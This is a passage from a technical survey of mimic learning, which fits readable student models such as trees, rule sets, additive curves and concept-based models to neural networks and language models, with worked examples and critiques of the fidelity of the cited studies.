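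Blended splits make a prediction harder to explain. Suppose a soft tree with one test sends an applicant right with probability 0.6. The right leaf gives a 90% chance of high risk and the left leaf 20%. The tree can average the leaves, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, but then the explanation has to cover both leaves. With eight levels, it has to cover 256 leaves and 255 tests. Frosst and Hinton therefore used only the most probable leaf, which gives 90% in the one-test example. This makes the tree slightly less accurate, but it reduces the explanation of an eight-level tree to the eight tests on one path.

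Each of those tests still has a weight for every pixel, so on images of 28 by 28 pixels the path involves 6,272 weights. The tests are readable only because one can display each test's weights as a picture. At a node that separates 3s from 8s, for example, the picture highlights the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The weights for a table of unrelated measurements don't form such a picture, so a soft test there is no easier to read than a unit in a network.

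A tree can also keep simple tests and have a linear model in each leaf. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) used such trees to imitate networks that play simple games by estimating the future reward of each action. The trees matched the networks better than CART trees did, with far fewer leaves. But a tree that closely matched its network on average didn't necessarily play as well, because success in a game can depend on a few critical situations.

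### Rule lists and rule sets

Each path through a tree is a rule, and exactly one of these rules applies to any input. In a rule list, each rule applies only if no earlier rule does, so the list can be shorter than a tree because it doesn't have to repeat the earlier conditions. The graduate students often missed this dependence.

The rules in a rule set have no order. In the simplest version, the set classifies an applicant as high risk if at least one rule applies and as low risk otherwise. For example, the rules might be "at least three missed payments" and "income below 25,000 and a previous default". A person can check each rule without reading the others. With more than two classes, though, rules for different classes can apply to the same input, so the set needs a way to settle conflicts.

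The Bastani study found that rule lists and rule sets had lower fidelity than trees. Fitting a rule set to the diabetes model failed, probably because there were 384 features. On a task where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, trees had much higher fidelity, but the comparison was uneven because the rule-learning programs needed the four continuous measurements cut into ranges, which turned them into 28 features. Users answered questions about the controller roughly as well with a rule set as with a tree.

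Newer programs search for rules more thoroughly. CORELS, which Vidal and Ferry describe, finds the best possible order for a given collection of candidate rules. It can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small set of features, because the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the number of features. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses an evolutionary search that rewards rule sets for being concise and for matching a neural network. The search works even without the network's original training data.

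### Searching for the best tree

Growing a tree one test at a time can miss a very good tree. Suppose a teacher classifies an applicant as high risk if exactly one of two conditions is true, and each condition is true for half the applicants, independently of the other. A tree with three tests would match this teacher perfectly. But testing either condition alone leaves both sides half high risk and half low risk, so impurity doesn't fall and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues stops.

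Exact methods avoid this by searching over whole trees. They use mathematical bounds to rule out large groups of trees without building them, and can prove that no tree of the permitted size does better on the given data. Vidal and Ferry report that on ordinary prediction tasks, optimal trees are often a few percentage points more accurate than CART trees. They point out that the same programs can produce students when trained on the teacher's outputs instead of the true labels. One family of these programs suits mimic learning well, because its running time depends mainly on the number of features and possible thresholds, not on the number of cases, and querying the teacher for more cases takes little computation. When a full search would take too long, the program SPLIT searches exactly near the top of the tree and adds the lower tests one at a time.

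In practice, the gain from exact search may be small. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) studied trees in which a leaf can give its own answer or pass the case to a black-box model. They compared exact search, CART trees whose leaves they converted afterwards, and a version of CART that accounts for the black box while growing the tree. Over 15 datasets, the average error rates of the three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. The gaps reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently best. Exact search did beat converted CART on artificial data where the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others.

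These trees learned from the true labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about students. Its design could still help with explanation, because the tree marks the cases it doesn't explain. On bird photographs, a tree of depth eight that tested recognisable attributes of the birds decided 57% of cases itself and passed on the rest.

### When a small tree exists

A better search doesn't help when no small tree matches the teacher. Suppose a network outputs whether an odd number of 20 yes-or-no features are "yes". The answer always depends on all 20 features, so an exact tree needs a leaf for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million.

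Even when a small tree exists, finding it through queries alone is NP-hard, as Boix-Adserà (2024) notes in *Towards a theory of model distillation*. The paper also shows that looking inside the network can make the problem much easier if the network represents the tree's partial paths in a simple way.

A partial path is a combination of conditions, such as "at least two missed payments and income below 25,000". The requirement is that a weighted sum of the activations of the network's units equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and that the weights are not too large. The method then has two stages:

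1. Start with single conditions. For each one, fit a weighted sum of the activations and keep the condition if the fit is good. Extend the surviving conditions by one more condition, test again, and repeat up to the chosen depth.
2. Assemble the best tree from the surviving combinations.

The first stage stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of combinations with small weights. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features, the number of units and the size of the tree, but for some input distributions it also doubles with each extra level of depth.

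Boix-Adserà tested this on networks that had learned random trees with 100 yes-or-no features. For trees of depth three, the method recovered trees that matched on every input in all five trials, except when it kept very few combinations at each step. At depth five, the recovered trees were correct on 97% to 100% of inputs after the method had checked about 540,000 combinations, or 0.02% of those possible. Because these networks had learned small trees, the experiment doesn't show how often networks trained on real data are close to a small tree. The method also needs access to the network's activations, not just its outputs.

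Two other theoretical results help show which networks suit a tree. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies functions that trees of simple tests can approximate to any accuracy. It proves that if there is even a weak general limit on the depth this takes, then a single fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution of inputs. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) studies networks that work on graphs by applying the same step repeatedly at every node. It proves that even if a simple tree describes that step, a single tree for the whole computation can be too large to write down. For such a network, a short program with a loop would be a better student than a tree.

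## Fitting an additive model or an ensemble of small trees

A decision tree gives the same output for every input that reaches a given leaf. If a network's risk score falls steadily as income rises, a tree can only approximate this decline with steps, and each additional step requires another test. An additive model can represent the decline with one curve.

### One curve per feature

An additive student predicts a constant plus one contribution from each feature. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted such students to neural networks by minimising the squared error:

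$$\min_{h_0,\dots,h_p} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{p} h_i(x_i^t)\Big)^2$$

Here F(xᵗ) is the teacher's output for query t, either a logit for a classifier or a score for a regression network, and hᵢ is the feature shape for feature i. Each feature shape usually averages zero over the query set, so the constant h₀ is the teacher's average output.

Suppose the bank fits an additive student to the logit for default, with a constant of −1.5. The curve for missed payments is −0.4 for none, 0.5 for one, 1.6 for two and 1.8 for three. The income curve falls from 0.7 at 20,000 to −0.2 at 30,000 and then stays flat. The curves plotted together are a model-level explanation. They show, for example, that a second missed payment raises the score much more than a third does.

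The same curves give an instance-level explanation when read at one applicant's values. For an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000, the student's logit is −1.5 + 1.6 − 0.2 = −0.1, or a 48% chance of default. Relative to the average, missed payments raised the logit by 1.6 and income lowered it by 0.2. If the network's own logit for this applicant is 0.6, the curves leave 0.7 unexplained, and the bank should show this difference next to the contributions.

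Tan and colleagues built the curves in two ways. The first, boosted trees, fits a small tree on one feature to the remaining error, then moves on to the next feature, cycling through all the features many times. Each feature's curve is the sum of its trees. The second uses splines, which are smoothly joined cubic pieces, with a penalty for wiggly curves. The two kinds of student gave very similar results, although the trees followed sudden jumps better and were more jagged where data were sparse.

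### Fidelity compared with other methods

Other methods produce one curve per feature without fitting a student. Partial dependence sets income to 30,000 for every applicant, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other incomes. Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features, and Tan and colleagues turned them into curves by averaging income's Shapley values over all applicants with the same income. They did the same with a gradient method, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature.

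The comparison used five tabular datasets and networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) between each explanation's predictions and the network's, so a lower value means a closer match.

| Source of the curves | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Telescope signals | Pneumonia deaths | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted-tree student | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
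| Spline student | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged Shapley values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The students matched the network most closely on every dataset, as one would expect, since only they were trained to do so. But they didn't match it well on bike rentals, where they missed its predictions by 0.92, while the network missed the true values by 0.38. On the pneumonia data, all five explanations predicted the true outcomes about equally well, with AUCs between 0.819 and 0.823, even though the students matched the network more closely.

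Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that if the features are independent, summing the centred partial dependence curves gives the additive student with the smallest possible squared error. With correlated features, partial dependence queries the network on unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. In simulated data where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, the summed curves had an R² of only 0.54 with a neural network's outputs. Fitting one weight per curve raised the R² by 0.27.

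Which unfitted method works better also depends on the data. On 13 real datasets and four types of model, Selbæk and Hammer found an average R² of 0.80 for curves made from Shapley values and 0.70 for partial dependence. Tan and colleagues, however, found partial dependence closer to the network on bike-rental and loan data. Fitting a student avoids having to guess which of the two will work better.

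### Whether the curves describe the network

A student's curves could reflect patterns in the data instead of what the network learned. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia records in which medical experts had used cut-points to divide measurements such as blood oxygen and breathing rate into ranges. The students received the original continuous measurements and the network's outputs, but not the cut-points. Their curves still had steps at the expected places. In a similar test, they added 1 to the bike-rental figure whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The student's humidity curve showed a bump over that range.

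The curves can also reveal faults in the network. A credit-scoring competition run by FICO specified the direction in which 16 features should affect the prediction. The network matched 15 of these directions, but its prediction rose with the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, when it should have fallen. The researchers then varied this feature directly in the network's inputs, and the prediction rose for 70% of applicants. This check is worth repeating for any surprising curve, because it tests the network without relying on the student.

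The group drew more cautious conclusions in a later revision of the paper, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018, revised 2023). They stress that a network with interactions has no unique additive explanation, because each method divides the joint effects among the features differently. Correlated features cause a similar problem. When the researchers doubled bike rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network, a bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.99. The network may have used both features, or the student may have split the effect between them. Finding out would require changing one feature at a time in the network's inputs. Without that test, it is safer to read the two curves together.

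### Adding pairs of features

An additive student cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. It can only add an average of the joint effect to the features' separate curves. Adding pairwise terms hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) lets the student capture interactions, and *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) recommends displaying each term as a heat map.

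On the bike rental data, adding pairwise terms reduced the student's error against the true values from 0.98 to 0.60. One important pair was the time of day and whether it was a working day. Demand peaked from 7 to 9 am and from 5 to 7 pm on working days, but around midday at weekends. A single curve for time of day has to blend these two patterns. On the pneumonia and credit data, pairwise terms made almost no difference.

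These terms make the student harder to read. To see how the time of day affects predictions, for example, a reader has to combine its curve with every heat map that includes it. Part of an effect can also move between a curve and a heat map without changing any prediction, so the curve alone can be misleading.

Interactions can also make it harder to compute a guarantee about a single decision, such as the smallest set of features that fixes the outcome however the others vary within a permitted range. In an additive model without interactions, each feature has its own worst-case effect, so an auditor can free the features with the smallest effects first, until their combined effect could change the outcome. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, studied additive models whose curves are small neural networks. They found that the number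 of checks grows in proportion to the number of features when there are no interactions. With terms that combine even a fixed number of features, it can grow exponentially in the worst case, though the problem is manageable if the interactions are few and overlap little.

It therefore helps to include only a few pairs, but the 12 features in the bike data form 66 pairs and the 46 in the pneumonia data form 1,035. The usual method greedily adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a large pretrained network to each dataset, looked for the feature combinations that most affected its output on individual cases, and kept the most frequent ones. Additive models with these terms predicted better on average than models with greedily chosen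 pairs. These models were trained on the true labels, so they were not students, but the search requires only a network's outputs and could also select terms for a student.

### Ensembles of small trees

A boosted ensemble of trees that each test several features can capture interactions without anyone choosing them in advance. In *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) used such ensembles to imitate networks trained on data from 398 children with acute respiratory failure in an intensive care unit. Each child's record had 109 inputs, including measurements from the first four days on a ventilator. The main task was to predict which children would die within 60 days, as 80 did.

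The researchers tried two pipelines:

- **Through a second classifier.** They took the activations of the network's last hidden layer, trained a logistic regression on them with the true labels, and fitted the student to the regression's probabilities.
- **Directly.** They fitted the student to the network's own probabilities.

In both cases, the student had up to 100 trees with at most eight leaves each, and was trained on the original inputs to minimise squared error. The table shows AUCs for predicting death. An autoencoder is a network that first learns to reconstruct its inputs, and an LSTM is one that reads the measurements day by day.

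| Teacher | Teacher | Boosted-tree student | Single-tree student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.668 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.738 | 0.714 |
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.767 | 0.712 |
| Feedforward network + regression | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.693 |
| Autoencoder + regression | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| LSTM + regression | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.698 |

Boosted trees trained on the true labels scored 0.723, so learning from a network helped. But the scores varied by 0.05 to 0.09 between test splits, more than most of the gaps between teachers and boosted students. Although neither pipeline was consistently better, the direct one is preferable for explanation because the other trains the student to imitate the regression's predictions rather than the network's. The single trees did clearly worse, but they had no size limit and probably overfitted, so the results are weak evidence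 about small trees.

Che and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unclear how closely the students matched their teachers. The LSTM received only the daily measurements, but its student received all 109 inputs, so the student could attribute a prediction to a feature that the LSTM never received.

The most important features included the average airway pressure on the first day and the first day's change in the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supplied. Two standard scores that doctors use to estimate a child's risk of death also ranked highly. These rankings are medically plausible, but importance scores are little help in understanding what the student does. The importance scores for all inputs add up to 1, and the top four features for each mortality student account for only 12% to 20% of that total.

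The trees are hardly more readable, since a hundred trees with seven tests each make 700 tests. Che and colleagues displayed the most important tree from each student, but that tree's output is only one of up to 100 terms, and the others can reverse its effect. They acknowledged that an ensemble can be harder to interpret than a single tree. The boosted additive student also contains many trees, but it stays readable because each tree uses only one feature, and all the trees for a feature add up to one curve. Trees that test up to three features don't combine in this way.

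*Demystifying the Black Box*, a review of predictive models in neurocritical care, lists tree structure, partial dependence plots and feature importance as the ways to interpret Che and colleagues' student models. The student already approximates the network, and the plots and importance scores in turn approximate the student. Many tools calculate importance by averaging the absolute values of local scores. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls this "makeshift" because local methods were not designed to describe a whole model. Importance scores also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. To add this information, *φ-Table* (2025) selects the most important features, fits a linear model to the black box's output, and reports each feature's importance and direction separately.

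### Fitting the student while the network trains

The methods so far start from a finished network. Interactive Stepwise Influence, developed at Texas A&M by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *An Interpretable Neural Model with Interactive Stepwise Influence*, fits a shallow model during the network's training and lets it influence the network. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the network on the training data and fit the shallow model to its outputs.
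2. Calculate the shallow model's own predictions for the same data.
3. Update the network's weights, using the shallow model's predictions in place of the network's when calculating the error.

Suppose an applicant defaulted, so the correct output is 1, and the network outputs 0.9 while the shallow model outputs 0.6. With the usual loss, ordinary training adjusts the network in proportion to its own error of 0.1. Interactive Stepwise Influence uses the shallow model's error of 0.4 instead, so its adjustment is four times as large. The method only substitutes the shallow model's prediction for the network's, so it also works with trees, which have no usable gradient.

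Saving the shallow model from every round shows how each feature's weight changes as the network learns. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two classes, six informative features and 120 noise features. The difference between the classes was smaller for each successive informative feature. As training went on, the weights of the noise features approached zero. Over 100 runs, the final model included a noise feature in 3% of cases, compared with about 20% for ordinary mimic learning and for a linear model trained on the true labels.

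These results are hard to interpret, however, because the data must have differed from their description. According to the description, the strongest feature differs between the classes by seven standard deviations, so it should separate them almost perfectly on its own. Yet none of the methods, including the ordinary neural network, had an AUC above 0.92.

On real data, the method predicted better than ordinary mimic learning, with an AUC of 0.655 against 0.579 for credit-card defaults and 0.971 against 0.926 for handwritten digits. An ordinary network of the same design had AUCs of 0.613 and 0.995 on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that joint training keeps the shallow model close to the network, but they didn't report fidelity, and the third step penalises the shallow model's errors on the true labels rather than its disagreement with the network.

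More fundamentally, Interactive Stepwise Influence changes the network instead of explaining a finished one, so it is an option only for someone still building the network and willing to alter it.

### Choosing a type of student

The revised paper by Tan and colleagues includes a study of how well people can use different student models. Fifty people with some training in machine learning or a related field each saw one student model distilled from the same bike-rental network and answered questions about it.

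| Student | Error on true rentals (RMSE) | Described the two daily peaks | Calculated the effect of a change correctly | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 5 features | 1.07 | 75% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Tree, 4 levels | 1.16 | 0% | 25% | 17.5 |
| Additive, 2 features | 1.14 | 57% | 14% | 7.2 |
| Tree, 2 levels | 1.30 | 0% | 100% | 6.2 |
| Linear, 2 features | 1.54 | 0% | 83% | 5.2 |
| Five overlapping rules | 1.47 | 67% | 0% | 14.9 |

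The additive student models were best for seeing how demand depended on the time of day. With the five-feature version, 33% of people also found an error in the data, where the labels for spring and winter seemed to be swapped, compared with 8% with the four-level tree. The smallest tree and the linear model were better for exact calculations, probably because they give numbers that people would otherwise have to read off a plot. Each group had about 6 to 12 people, so only the largest differences mean much.

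The revised paper also concludes that students with interactions, such as trees, tend to be more accurate than additive ones. This is true of its additive students with pairwise terms on some datasets, but single trees beat the plain additive student on only two of the five. On bike rentals, the accurate tree had an error of 0.60, compared with 0.98 for the additive student, but it needed many more than 64 leaves. A tree with six levels and 64 leaves, already hard to read, had an error of about 1.0.

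For tabular data, an additive student is therefore a sensible first choice. To check whether it is enough, one can also fit a version with pairwise terms and a boosted ensemble that allows larger interactions, then compare all three with the network on the validation set. If all three match the network about equally well, the additive student's curves are enough, and if those curves are nearly straight, a linear student will do. If a few pairwise terms close most of the gap, their heat maps are worth adding. If only the ensemble matches well, the network depends on combinations that the curves and heat maps don't show, and the ensemble is useful for measuring how much they leave out, even if nobody reads its trees.

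A small tree is better for finding which groups the network treats differently, such as the older patients with high cholesterol in the diabetes model. It also suits users who need to trace a decision by hand. When no small tree matches the network on all inputs, one may still match it on a narrower set, such as applicants near the bank's approval cut-off.

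## Finding readable inputs for images, text and language models

Income and missed payments are readable inputs because each means the same thing for every applicant. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a network 150,528 numbers, and a tree fitted to them might test whether the red value at row 112, column 80 is above 131. That pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next, so the test does not explain the network's decisions, even if the tree agrees with the network on every photograph. Frosst and Hinton could display their soft tree's weights as meaningful pictures only because handwritten digits are centred and similar in size.

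Text has the same problem, because networks represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that have no names. *DISK-CSV* (Babiker, Kim and Goebel, 2021) trains a simple student on embeddings. The student averages the embeddings of a text's words, which gives 128 numbers, and picks the class whose own 128 numbers are most similar. This calculation is easy to follow, but nobody can say what each number stands for, so the student is readable only when a user compares single words or phrases with a class, such as "not too bad" with "positive". On film reviews, the student was 81.9% accurate and its teacher 77.9%, so they disagreed on at least 4% of the reviews.

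### Inputs with a stable meaning

| Input | Example | Source of the value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image region | Patch 14 is visible | Software that divides the image into patches | Patch 14 shows something different in each image |
| Word or phrase | The letter contains "redundancy" | A text search | The search misses context, as in "no risk of redundancy" |
| Hand-made attribute | The bird has grey legs | A person who labels each case | Labelling is slow and covers only what people thought to record |
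| Detected concept | A detector finds grey legs | Another model | The detector can be wrong |

Image regions work well for explaining a single prediction, as LIME does by hiding parts of the input. A student model that explains the network across all inputs needs features that mean the same thing in every example, such as words, concepts or the news attributes that XFake used.

For text, a language model can act as the detector by answering a plain question about each case, such as whether an applicant's letter gives a specific reason for a missed payment. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) grows a tree of such questions, which a language model rewords to separate the classes better. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) has a language model propose yes-or-no features and revise them over several rounds, then fits a logistic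 regression to the answers. The revisions raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Both methods learn from true labels, but either could supply readable inputs for a student.

### An additive student over object parts

In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) explained animal-recognition networks in terms of body parts. Each filter in a convolutional network scans the image for a pattern. Chen and colleagues trained their networks so that each filter in the last convolutional layer responded to one part, such as an eye or a leg. They then looked at what activated each filter and named the part by hand. In an ordinary network, a filter often responds to a mixture of things, so the parts would need separate detectors.

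For an image I, the student approximates the network's logit ŷ by

$$\hat{y} \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i(I)\, y_i$$

Here yᵢ is the strength of filter i's response and αᵢ(I) is its weight for this image. Their product is the filter's contribution, and the contribution of the legs is the sum over all the leg filters. The weights vary between images, so the head can count for more in a standing bird and the wings in a flying one.

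Many different explanations can fit the same logit equally well. Suppose the logit is 6, b is 1, and the head, wing and foot filters respond with strengths of 4, 5 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 give contributions of 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, and adding b gives the logit. A weight of 1.25 on the head and zero on the others also gives 5. In practice, students trained only to match the logit tended to base their explanations on only a few filters.

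Chen and colleagues countered this by adding a second loss, which penalises weights whose proportions differ from those of a set of prior weights, w:

$$\min \; \Big(\hat{y} - b - \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\Big)^2 + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{t}}\, \mathcal{L}(\alpha, w)$$

The prior weight of a filter is the slope of the network's logit with respect to that filter's activation, summed over all positions in the image. These slopes are only a rough guide, so the second loss gets less weight as training goes on, falling to a tenth of its starting weight by the 100th pass through the data (t = 100).

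To check the contributions, the researchers switched off all the filters for each part of a dog in turn, recorded how much the network's score fell, and scaled the falls to add up to the full score. The student's contributions differed from these values by 16.4% of the average score without the prior weights and 8.9% with them. For eyes, the error fell from 39.9% to 18.1%. Accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the students' average accuracy for the four network designs was between 91.6% and 96.7% without the prior weights and between 92.6% and 95.6% with them.

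The animal students' scores typically differed from their network's scores by at most 4% to 5% of the network's score range. The match was worse for faces, where the student used 39 other attributes to explain judgements such as "young" or "attractive". For "attractive", the network was 81.5% accurate and the student 74.9%. Using more attributes improved the match, so part of the gap came from missing concepts.

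This student is only partly shallow, because a 152-layer network calculates the weights for each image. A reader can see that the head contributed 2 points but not why its weight was 0.5. The weights also change from image to image, so no single set describes the network's overall behaviour.

### Routing cases among several students

One set of rules may not suit every image of a class. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, therefore fit several students, each for a different group of images:

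1. Train detectors for named concepts on the network's internal representation of each image. Keep a concept only if its detector reaches an accuracy or AUC of 0.7 on validation data.
2. Train a student that applies logical rules to the concepts, together with a selector that decides which images it handles. The selector must give the student at least a set share of the images.
3. Train a new network on what the student left unexplained, concentrating on the images it did not handle.
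4. Repeat with the new network as the teacher. Stop when the students cover at least 90% of the images or the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%.

For one species, the bay-breasted warbler, the first student's rules used a solid belly pattern, the second's a multicoloured back and the fourth's grey legs. Across 200 bird species, one network was 92% accurate, and its six students were 91% accurate on the 95% of images they covered. This comparison favours the students, because the network itself did badly on the images they left out. Ghosh and colleagues also report accuracy instead of agreement with the network. The selectors are neural networks too, so a reader can follow the rule for an image but can't tell why that student handled it.

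The rules exposed a fault in a network that separated waterbirds from landbirds. The network was 96% accurate for waterbirds pictured on water but 67% for those on land. For one waterbird that it mistook for a landbird, the student's rule included "forest". The researchers removed background information from the network's representation and fitted new students, which were about 90% accurate on both backgrounds.

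### Language models that make narrow decisions

A language model is easiest to imitate when it chooses between options described by a few named fields, because the prompt writer knows every value. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a logistic regression to language models' choices between two options, A and B, that differ on four attributes. Each model answers three times, and the share of answers that pick A is used as a rough soft label. Suppose A is 2 points better on price and 1 point worse on safety, and the regression weights are 0.6 for price and 1.5 for safety. The regression's logit for A is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of choosing A, and safety is the main reason for preferring B.

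Prompt writers can also vary the attributes independently, which avoids correlated features. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) does this for freelancers' profiles with a full factorial design, which includes every combination of the chosen values. Some of these combinations may be unrealistic. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) fitted a similar model to 10,000 immigration choices by the now outdated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that most attributes had statistically significant weights. With so many choices, even tiny effects can be significant, so this finding doesn't establish that the fitted model has high fidelity.

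*Pando* (2026) lets researchers test explanations against a known answer by training language models to follow decision trees that use one to four of ten named fields. A good explanation should recover those fields. Language models in ordinary use may not follow any such tree.

Free text first has to be turned into readable inputs. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) compares each sentence of a text with 10 to 100 learned prototypes, each represented by a typical sentence from the training data. A linear model then converts the similarities into class scores. In a hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to the "cleanliness" prototype, whose weight is 0.95, so it adds 0.87 to the score for "positive". Across four language models and four tasks, such as sorting film reviews and consumer complaints, the students' predictions matched their teachers'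 on an average of 89.6% of texts. A separate neural network calculates the similarities, so that step remains opaque.

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) studied Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. For each prompt, another language model suggests concepts for and against the verdict, and the method keeps those that fit the words that most influenced the judge. In one example, the judge wrongly called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful, and the explanation was "cutting off heads" despite "culinary context". The method then merges similar concepts into general rules, checking that each new label covers the concepts it replaces.

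On seven datasets, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of prompts, while a decision tree over words agreed on 22% to 71%. For Llama Guard, the word tree had equal or higher agreement on six of the seven datasets, but these figures partly overstate how well it matched the model. On one of these datasets, it agreed on 63% of prompts with an F1 of only 0.08, so nearly all of the agreement came from one class. The rules agreed on 60% with an F1 of 0.66. Without the check on merged labels, agreement with Granite Guardian on one dataset fell from 99% to zero.

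The rules also missed a weakness of the judge. When the researchers surrounded prompts with unrelated text, Granite Guardian's accuracy on one dataset fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness, but it is a fault in an explanation because the rules no longer describe what the judge does. People also found the rules hard to use. In a study of 18 colleagues, those who saw the rules correctly predicted 60% of the judge's verdicts, and those who saw the word tree correctly predicted 58%.

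Researchers can also ask a language model to write down its criteria, but these may not match its behaviour. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs for judging which of two answers is better. A committee of fewer than 20 of these programs matched existing preference labels 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the best language-model judge. But the researchers chose the programs by how well they matched the labels, so the committee doesn't explain how Claude would judge. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) builds decision trees from rules written by a language model, and warns that the rules may be wrong for subjects the model knows little about. In Butler and colleagues' credit-risk task, the language model was right only 50.7% of the time when asked directly, and it strongly favoured one class. A logistic regression built on features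 the model suggested gave balanced predictions and was more useful than the model's own decisions, but it did not describe how the model made them.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. To make predictions for a new table, it reads the labelled rows along with the new case and needs no further training. The columns are already readable, but the queries have to be chosen carefully, because the model can copy the answer if a query is one of the labelled rows. In an example from *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026), the teacher puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the true class when this happens, which leaves the student nothing to learn beyond the label.

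Tanna and colleagues avoid this by splitting the rows into five parts and labelling each part with a teacher trained only on the other four. The drawback for explanation is that the labels come from five slightly different teachers, none of them trained on all the rows. Fresh cases avoid both problems, because a single teacher trained on all the rows can label them.

Across 153 datasets, the best teacher had an average AUC of 0.908 and its boosted-tree student 0.882. On tables with more than 21 features, the student was hardly better than boosted trees trained on the true labels. It makes predictions in about 2 milliseconds instead of 151, but it is not readable because it has 300 trees of up to 63 tests each. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) likewise includes a way to convert its model into a small neural network or a tree ensemble for a given dataset. The additive models of Jia and colleagues, which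 use only feature interactions from a foundation model, are much easier to read. Their average accuracy rank among six kinds of model on a set of regression tasks was 2.3, behind the foundation model's 1.6.

### Why open-ended writing is out of reach

In all these cases, the teacher makes the same kind of decision many times, the answer is a class or a score, and a short list of features covers much of what matters. But in open-ended writing, a language model produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time, and each choice can depend on everything before it. A student imitating it would need features for any subject a prompt might raise and rules for turning them into the next word, so it would no longer be shallow. Fidelity would also be hard to define, since two replies can mean the same thing but share few words.

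A student can still predict one narrow property of a reply, such as whether it is a refusal. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) converts logs of AI agents' actions into yes-or-no features and fits a decision tree that predicts how a run will turn out, not the text the agent writes. In an example about access control, the most informative feature was how the agent refused.

### Checking the concepts

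Detected concepts add a source of error that named columns don't have, because a detector may label yellow legs as grey. Ghosh and colleagues' AUC threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since a detector at that level ranks a bird without the concept above a bird with it in about three of ten pairs.

Researchers can measure the concept detector's errors, including those for each group of interest, by having people label the concepts in a sample of the query set. They can then give the student the human labels instead of the detector's scores. When Ghosh and colleagues corrected 20 concepts in this way on difficult bird images, the students' accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. For an explanation, the relevant measure is fidelity. If fidelity rises with the human labels, detector errors caused part of the mismatch between the student and the network. If it falls, the network may be making the same mistakes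 as the detector, which is quite possible when the detector uses the network's own representation.

A detector's score can also reflect information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. A score of 0.83 for "grey legs" may be high partly because the background is water. The student can then match the network closely even though its rules present the background's effect as an effect of the legs. The hotel review in Wei and colleagues' paper shows a similar problem. A sentence that complains of "only a few cold pastries" but praises the coffee adds 0.45 to the positive score because it resembles the "breakfast" prototype. A reader who sees only the label "breakfast" would not know whether the guest liked the breakfast.

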